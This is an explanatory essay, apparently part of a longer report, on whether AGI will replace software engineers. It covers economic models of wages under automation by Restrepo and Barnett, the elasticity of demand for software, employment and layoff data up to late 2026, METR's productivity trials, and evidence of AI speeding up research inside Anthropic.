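The relevant α is the highest among the tasks a person can do, because that is where their work saves the most compute. Restrepo finds that if AI also does that task, the person's wage equals this maximum. If only people do the task, they earn less than the maximum, because so many people can do it that machines aren't worth using. At any wage above the maximum, it would be cheaper to automate the task.

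Wages stay above zero in this model, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Suppose all work is bottleneck work, and replicating what all workers together do would take 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although their pay may be the same as before.

Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that they might one day perform 10^54. By those figures, today's computers could replicate at most 100,000 brains. But agents already write nearly all the code at some companies, so the α for coding is evidently far lower than the brain estimates imply.

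The model is less reassuring than it can seem. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated, and the limit on wages applies to those jobs as well. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the survival of most jobs as Restrepo's finding.

### What an engineer could earn

Suppose an engineer writes code and settles requirements with customers. Replacing an hour of the coding costs $2 in compute. Replacing an hour of settling requirements is impossible at first. Later it costs $300, then $30 after compute becomes ten times cheaper.

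| Stage | Compute to replace an hour of coding | Compute to replace an hour of requirements work | Most the engineer can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can only code | $2 | Not yet possible | No limit set by compute |
| AI can do both | $2 | $300 | $300 |
| Compute is ten times cheaper | $0.20 | $30 | $30 |

In the second stage, the engineer moves from coding to requirements work. An employer would pay $100 for an hour of it, because the AGI would cost $300. Premise 3 is then false for this employer, even though the AGI can do the whole job. The $300 is only a ceiling on pay, and competition could push pay well below it if every displaced programmer moved into requirements work. In the third stage, the engineer, with the same skill as before, has to accept $30 or leave.

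The drop from $300 to $30 happens during the transition. In Restrepo's long run, each α and the price of compute settle at final values, so the ceiling stops falling. He doesn't say how high it will be then or how long it will take to stop falling. Figures for language models give a rough idea of the possible speed. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, which is roughly a threefold gain every year. If the cost of requirements work fell as fast, it would go from $300 to $30 in about two years, though the cost of running a model may not follow the cost of training one.

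Restrepo also finds that the type of shortage affects how suddenly wages change. If AI can already do a task but compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful but AI cannot yet do the task, wages can drop suddenly once it can. For example, requirements work might pay engineers $500 an hour while no machine can do it, then $300 as soon as a new model can, because they lose the $200 premium they earned for being the only option.

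An engineer who can earn only $30 an hour in software would be better off doing electrical repairs if they knew how and if replacing an hour of that work cost $80 in compute and machinery. Everyone in that economy could have work at a positive wage even if no one worked as a software engineer.

### Objections to the model

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. If a small, representative group of them withdrew to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they earned before. In an efficient economy no rearrangement can raise total output, so the group must contribute at least as much outside the zone, and a competitive market pays them for that contribution. The argument is about total wages, so engineers could still lose a great deal while other workers gain.

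In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but people today would be moving from partial automation to full. Historically, wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power that workers would no longer be paid what their work is worth.

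The zone is the weakest part of the argument. In the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object that AI might already have used up the wood, land and other resources that people there would need. Benzell adds that investors might stop buying tools for people because building more machines would be more profitable. Even so, he gives about a 70% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production depends on other scarce resources, but expects AGI to help supply more land and energy.

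Thompson and colleagues also think the transition could be very slow, because AI would have to become much cheaper before many tasks were worth automating. They cite a computer vision study which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate is hard to apply to programming. A cost that halves every year stays above a wage for 20 years only if it starts about a million times higher, and AI coding starts nowhere near that. Their example of a task on which progress was slow is also out of date. In August 2025 the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was 16%, against a human average of 62%, but about a year later GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered the test's successor.

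### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, reaches a darker conclusion by treating AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labour. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × L^a × K^b

L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

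wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

In a Cobb-Douglas model with exponents of 0.6 on labour and 0.4 on capital, wages fall by about 60% if AGI makes the supply of labour ten times larger and nothing else changes, because each worker has a tenth as much capital to work with. If capital also grows tenfold, wages return to their original level.

Land can't grow tenfold, though. If it accounts for part of output, so that b is only 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers wages by 21%, and a thousandfold increase halves them. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives. But he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually, while the number of AGIs keeps growing.

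When all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below the cost of food for long, since the workforce would shrink. AGIs need only electricity and hardware, so they could go on working at wages on which a person would starve. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He points out that this is fully compatible with comparative advantage.

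The disagreement with Restrepo is mainly about what is scarce. If only compute and human skill are scarce, total wages end up higher than before automation, but they may not if land or energy also limits output. The difference matters less for engineers than it seems, because someone used to earning $100 an hour would leave the profession long before the wage only just covered food. Low wages also needn't mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much better off as wages collapse, partly through income from investments. That income would help only people who own investments or receive a share of other people's.

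### Cheaper software and the demand for engineers

The calculation so far has left out the amount of software, but people buy more of most things when the price falls. Economists measure this with price elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 2%. When the elasticity is above 1, total spending on the product goes up as it gets cheaper. This is the basis of Jevons's paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using coal more efficiently led people in nineteenth-century Britain to burn more of it.

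Optimists expect the same with software, but demand does not always grow as it did for coal. Farming became much more productive without food taking up more of the economy, because, as Patel put it, "you eat enough, and then you're done". His guest Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, gave insulin as another example. Demand for software seems more likely to grow, since there are many small jobs that nobody has thought worth writing a program for. Still, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether demand will grow by more than the price falls.

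Even if it does, more spending on software does not necessarily mean more spending on engineers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, describe two opposing effects within a company. Producing more software takes more labour, but higher productivity reduces the labour needed for each piece. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the work AI does. Suppose that, in the $100,000 project from earlier, AI does its part at a twentieth of the human cost and engineers do the rest at unchanged pay.

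| Share of the original work AI does | New price of a project | Human work left per project | Projects needed to keep all engineers busy | Elasticity required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $43,000 | 40% | 2.5 times as many | 1.09 |
| 80% | $24,000 | 20% | 5 times as many | 1.13 |
| 98% | $6,900 | 2% | 50 times as many | 1.46 |
| 100% | $5,000 | None | No number is enough | None is enough |

When AI does part of the work, demand usually has to be only slightly elastic to save every job, so the optimistic argument is reasonable. That argument doesn't extend to AI that does everything and costs less than people, because customers could then order a thousand times as much software without needing a single extra engineer.

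*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where AI workers compete with people for jobs, and shows that the effect on unemployment depends on demand. In the simulation, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 and 0.3 points at elasticities of 4 and 8, because growing firms put the AI into new positions. AI did about a third of the work in every case, however, so the simulation corresponds to the upper rows of the table.

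*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that cheaper production increases demand for an occupation only if demand for the work is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the people doing it. *Jevons Inversion* makes the related objection that the Jevons paradox, as people usually apply it to engineers, assumes "the same people do the work".

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily AI can replace people. It is low when each depends on the other and high when either can do the work. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages as long as the elasticity is below about 3, and reduces labour's share of income once it is above 1. Between 1 and 3, workers therefore earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. For an AGI that could do any engineer's task, the elasticity on those tasks would be far above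 3. In Restrepo's equation it is infinite, because an hour of human work and α units of compute are interchangeable.

### Copies and speed

Even if AGIs were only as good as human engineers, their numbers could grow faster because, as Gubrud noted, a new copy doesn't need twenty years of education. Barnett expects the number of AGIs to grow at least as fast as companies can manufacture hardware.

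Suppose the world's hardware can at first run a million copies of an AGI, each as good and as fast as the median engineer. With 25 to 50 million human developers, this changes little. If the amount of hardware doubles every two years and the compute each copy needs falls by two-thirds every year, there will be about 76 million copies after three years. They would outnumber human developers even if no copy became more skilled.

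The owners could also use the extra compute to run each copy faster. A program that matches an engineer's work but runs 50 times as fast does a year's work in about a week. This helps with tasks that 50 engineers couldn't divide among themselves, such as tracing a fault in which every clue depends on the one before. Copies could also share what they learn. If one copy spent a month finding out why a bank's payment system rejects transfers at midnight, and could store the answer, every other copy could have it the same day. Engineers with ten years at the bank would then lose one of their best remaining advantages.

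"Human-level" may therefore describe AI for only a short time, even if each copy's judgement stays at the human level for much longer. That time could be extended by scarce chips and electricity, or by delays in the outside world, such as waiting for a customer who answers questions once a day however fast the AGI thinks.

Speed also weakens the argument from comparative advantage, which assumes that people and machines can work together at no extra cost. Patel argues that companies will organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people, and that it will be hard to fit a person into that process even where the person would be cheaper. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, agreed that a person doing a tenth of a job could lower the quality or speed of the whole job.

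If 500 agents that cost $2 an hour each have to wait an hour for an engineer's answer, the wait costs $1,000, or less if the agents can do other work in the meantime. If they can't, the answer has to be worth more than $1,000 before the company can pay the engineer anything, so it might not be worth using even an engineer who works for free. Engineers who worked alone would avoid this problem. An engineer could build a tennis club's booking page without holding up any agents, but the club would have no reason to pay more than the price of having an AGI build it.

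## What has happened to engineers' jobs so far

The number of programming jobs in the United States has grown since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but much more slowly than before. If AI could already do most of an engineer's work for less than an engineer costs, employers should be hiring fewer engineers.

### Employment and hiring

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve Board economists, uses a monthly survey of American households to track employment in the occupations that depend most on programming. About 3.7% of workers are "coders" in this sense, mostly software developers and people in similar jobs, but also some mathematicians and physicists. The number of coders grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

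Some of the slowdown could have come from weakness across the industries that employ coders. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff, including 100 coders, shrinks to 900. If it keeps the same mix of staff, it will have 90 coders. If it has only 80, something has reduced its need for coders in particular. Crane and Soto made this kind of comparison across all industries and found that something specific to coders had slowed growth in coding jobs by about 3 percentage points a year. Over three years that comes to roughly 500,000 jobs, against a starting total of 5.7 million.

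Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders will have found other work, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method misses people who became self-employed. AI also may not be the only cause. From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for research, which usually includes developers' salaries, over several years. A statistical test finds a break in the trend in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, though the gap became large only in mid-2024. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still showed slower growth, but about half of them were no longer statistically significant. Coders' average pay showed no break. The data end around the start of 2026, so they cover the first coding agents but none of the models released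 since.

Young workers seem to have borne most of the change. Economists at Stanford, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, used payroll records to compare age groups within the same occupations. Fortune (2025) reported their first results for the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in these occupations had fallen by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 and risen by 6% to 9% among more experienced workers. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the fall among young developers at 20%. Because that figure covers only developers, it doesn't show that the decline has worsened since the first results.

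Total employment can grow even when employment among the young falls this much. If a company has 100 developers, ten of them under 26, and it loses a fifth of that group while the number of older developers grows by 6%, it ends up with about 103.

Employment among young workers can fall without companies firing anyone. The Dallas Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, found that young workers' lower employment in occupations exposed to AI came mainly from fewer people entering those occupations. People also leave the age group by getting older. A company that stopped hiring anyone under 26 in November 2022 would have almost no developers aged 22 to 25 four years later, even if it kept all its existing staff.

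Job advertisements fit less well with the idea that AI caused the decline. The engineer Pallás notes in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) that American software postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. According to Crane and Soto, postings for developers on the jobs site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had recently edged up. Tech Times UK reports that listings were up 15% by October 2026, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery. So demand fell fastest when AI could write little more than snippets, and began to recover while agents were taking over most of the coding. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in online services explain the timing of the fall better than AI does, but they are a weaker explanation for why young developers have missed the recovery.

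The newest figures are mixed. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (November 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, while product managers were doing well and openings for designers were at a record low. Product managers decide what a product should do, so this is what one would expect if coding were getting cheap and companies were giving the remaining decisions to managers instead of engineers. But the openings come from about 9,000 technology companies, and most software engineers work for other kinds of business. *The data does not show mass unemployment*, by the computer scientist Lemire (2026), covered the whole United States and found that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021 and earned slightly more, $148,000 a year on average. Its figures stop before the strongest models came out.

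### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Some companies have said AI let them cut staff. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams. In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code.

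Narayanan and Kapoor looked into these cases and concluded that both companies were "AI washing", or using AI as a respectable excuse for job cuts. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit Block said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" there. Snap had lost money every year since it went public in 2017, and an activist investor was demanding cuts. About 150 of the jobs Snap cut were in its augmented reality division and spanned many roles, whereas cuts caused by AI coding would presumably have fallen on programmers across the company. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to its new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

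AI may still have played a part at Block or Snap, since a company in financial trouble is also the most likely to look for work that AI could take over. But other evidence suggests that firms exaggerate AI's role. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

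New York State requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI or automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one company had ticked it, Nespresso, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state. Companies may prefer not to tick the box, so the true number of layoffs due partly to AI or automation is probably higher, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher to account for a fifth of the total. The notices also don't cover jobs that companies never advertised, which is where the effect on young developers seems to be.

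Some employers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Expectations often turn out too high. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two years of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier year, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but 14% of respondents in the later year said it had.

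People can therefore lose their jobs to a machine that can't yet do them. Premise 3 of the replacement argument concerns employers who can have a machine do all of a worker's tasks, and many of the employers who cut jobs couldn't. According to a Fortune headline from November 2026, listed in the DeFoor Report's *AI and Jobs* (2026), companies are asking nearly 20% of American workers replaced by AI to come back. But companies are also still announcing layoffs. *AI and Jobs* lists the software company SUSE as laying off one worker in ten, "citing AI and automation".

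AI can also eliminate engineers' jobs without doing their work, by reducing demand for the product they maintain. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, laid off staff, including engineers who maintained the site, because fewer people needed it after they began asking chatbots instead.

### Experiments on productivity

The best-known experiment on AI and engineers' productivity is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved about 20%.

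The developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and nearly every part of that setup favoured the developers over the models. They knew their projects in detail, the projects had high standards, and the models could not work alone for long. The trial shows that a tool that wrote good code could still slow down an expert, but it is not evidence about the agents of late 2026.

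METR ran a second experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part and many would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, which were presumably the tasks on which it helped most.

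This makes the original design hard to repeat, since a trial needs people willing to work without AI. Researchers can ask engineers how much faster they have become, but the 2025 trial showed how wrong their answers can be. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report when assessing how much its models could speed up research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions.

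Even a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up developers would not be enough to determine its effect on jobs. In the GitHub study, developers who adopted AI tools wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software. A company that wants more software can also use any time saved to build it rather than cut jobs.

### Inside the AI companies

Engineers at AI companies get new models first and know best how to use them. If agents had made engineers unnecessary anywhere, it would probably be at those companies.

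In mid-2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to SmarterX, which covers AI for businesses. Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* specifies that this was a share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's codebase. Krieger's "effectively 100%" in February referred to most of Anthropic's products, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Gary Marcus replied that what Anthropic described was just faster coding, entirely under human control.

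Anthropic has grown quickly. Crane and Soto cite public reports that it had about 2,500 staff in early 2026, and ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* later gave a figure of about 5,000. Both are rough totals that include lawyers and salespeople, so they don't show how many engineers it hired. Its revenue has grown much faster than its staff, to about $9.4 million a year per employee, compared with $2.1 million at Google. Its hiring can't do much for engineers elsewhere. Crane and Soto estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people in early 2026, while the United States has several million coders.

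The best evidence about what AI contributes there comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Faster growth in training compute was not among the other causes.

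These figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

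If the estimate is right, though, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but didn't work on the assessment, estimates this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on how much compute is used to train it and how efficiently the training uses that compute. Compute wasn't growing any faster, so efficiency had to improve two to three times as fast as before. Improving efficiency takes researchers' work and experiments, which also need compute. If work and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

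Anthropic's staff informally estimated the figure at about 12. Their agreement with Cotra is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. Cotra's result also depends on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally.

By Amdahl's law, a job can be done ten times faster only if the work that people still do takes at most a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. With that speed-up, Anthropic would need far fewer people to do what it did in 2024. It has hired more people, presumably because it is trying to do far more.

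The work still left to people includes the most valuable part. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. People also still choose what to try. In an online discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about the speed-up at Anthropic, one participant described a team that could test many more product ideas than before but found "good ones about as often as before". Cherny's team was still talking to users and checking Claude's work, and staff across the company were building tools to keep track of their agents.

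This could change quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last and hardest parts of the work will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones.

### What continued hiring shows about AGI

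Companies still employ engineers, and some people conclude from this that AGI can't have arrived. That inference is weaker the more likely companies would be to keep engineers after AGI arrived.

The fact that companies still employ engineers is weak evidence against AGI having existed for a few months, but much better evidence against a cheap AGI having existed for years. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI has existed for three months. If it hasn't, companies will almost certainly still employ engineers, say with 99% probability. If it has, they probably will anyway, perhaps with 95% probability, because three months is too short for most of them to reorganise. Finding that companies still employ engineers should then lower the estimate only to 49%. But if a cheap AGI had existed for ten years, the probability that companies would still employ engineers might be only 20%,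 so the same finding would lower a 50% estimate to 17%.

Hiring responds sooner than employment. A company that stops hiring and loses 10% of its engineers a year still has 90% of them after one year and 59% after five. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so even if every company had stopped hiring engineers that day, the employment figures for December would hardly show it. The number of new hires would have collapsed, however. Demand has stalled, but hiring has not collapsed.

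Companies may still be hiring engineers for any of four reasons, each of which leads to different predictions: AGI doesn't exist yet, it is too new to have had much effect, it costs too much, or engineers keep a role even when it is available.

| Why companies still hire engineers | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do the whole job | Agents keep failing at particular parts of the job, however much time and compute they get | Teams without engineers build and maintain equally good software for years |
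| AI has only just become able to | New companies hire almost no engineers, while old ones shrink as people leave | New companies go on hiring engineers at the usual rate |
| AI can do it but costs too much | Hiring falls when compute gets cheaper, even if the models stay the same | Compute gets much cheaper and hiring doesn't change |
| Engineers keep a role | Years after AI becomes capable and cheap, companies still pay for engineers | Companies drop engineers, and neither customers nor regulators object |

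The total number of engineers is a poor way to tell these apart, because it can rise even as each project needs less human work, if cheaper software leads to enough new projects. The time engineers spend on each project is more informative.

New companies are especially useful to watch because they have no existing staff to keep on. If a company founded in 2027 builds a payment system with two people and a few hundred agents, while a bank employs 200 engineers to maintain a similar one, the bank may be keeping its engineers out of habit. It may also need them to work on twenty years of old code, so a fair comparison would require two systems of similar age.

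In October 2026, Anthropic's AI could not do the most important parts of training a model without people. This is direct evidence for the first explanation, and stronger evidence than the company's job advertisements. But it rules out AGI only under a demanding definition. Most skilled adults couldn't do that work either, so a system could fail at it and still meet Google DeepMind's definition of Competent AGI, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks.

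The high cost of compute probably explains some hiring too. At Nvidia, Catanzaro's team already spent far more on compute than on employees. An AI company also has unusually good alternative uses for its compute, such as training the next model or serving customers, so it might keep engineers on work that its agents could do, while a company with spare compute would not. The best test would be a sharp fall in the price of compute with no new models, but prices and models usually change together.

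Evidence that engineers have a lasting role is the hardest to find, because nobody has yet had a capable and cheap AGI for years. Companies could partly test this now by having agents maintain some products with engineers and similar products without them, then asking people who don't know which is which to judge the results two years later. If the products with engineers were better, engineers would have a role because they improved the software. If the products were equally good but customers still refused to buy the ones without engineers, the engineers' role would depend on customers' choice and could last however good the agents became.

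A fall in demand for software engineers does not show that AGI has arrived. Job postings for developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, when the AI that companies had did not meet any serious definition of AGI, and the decline began before GPT-4 was released.
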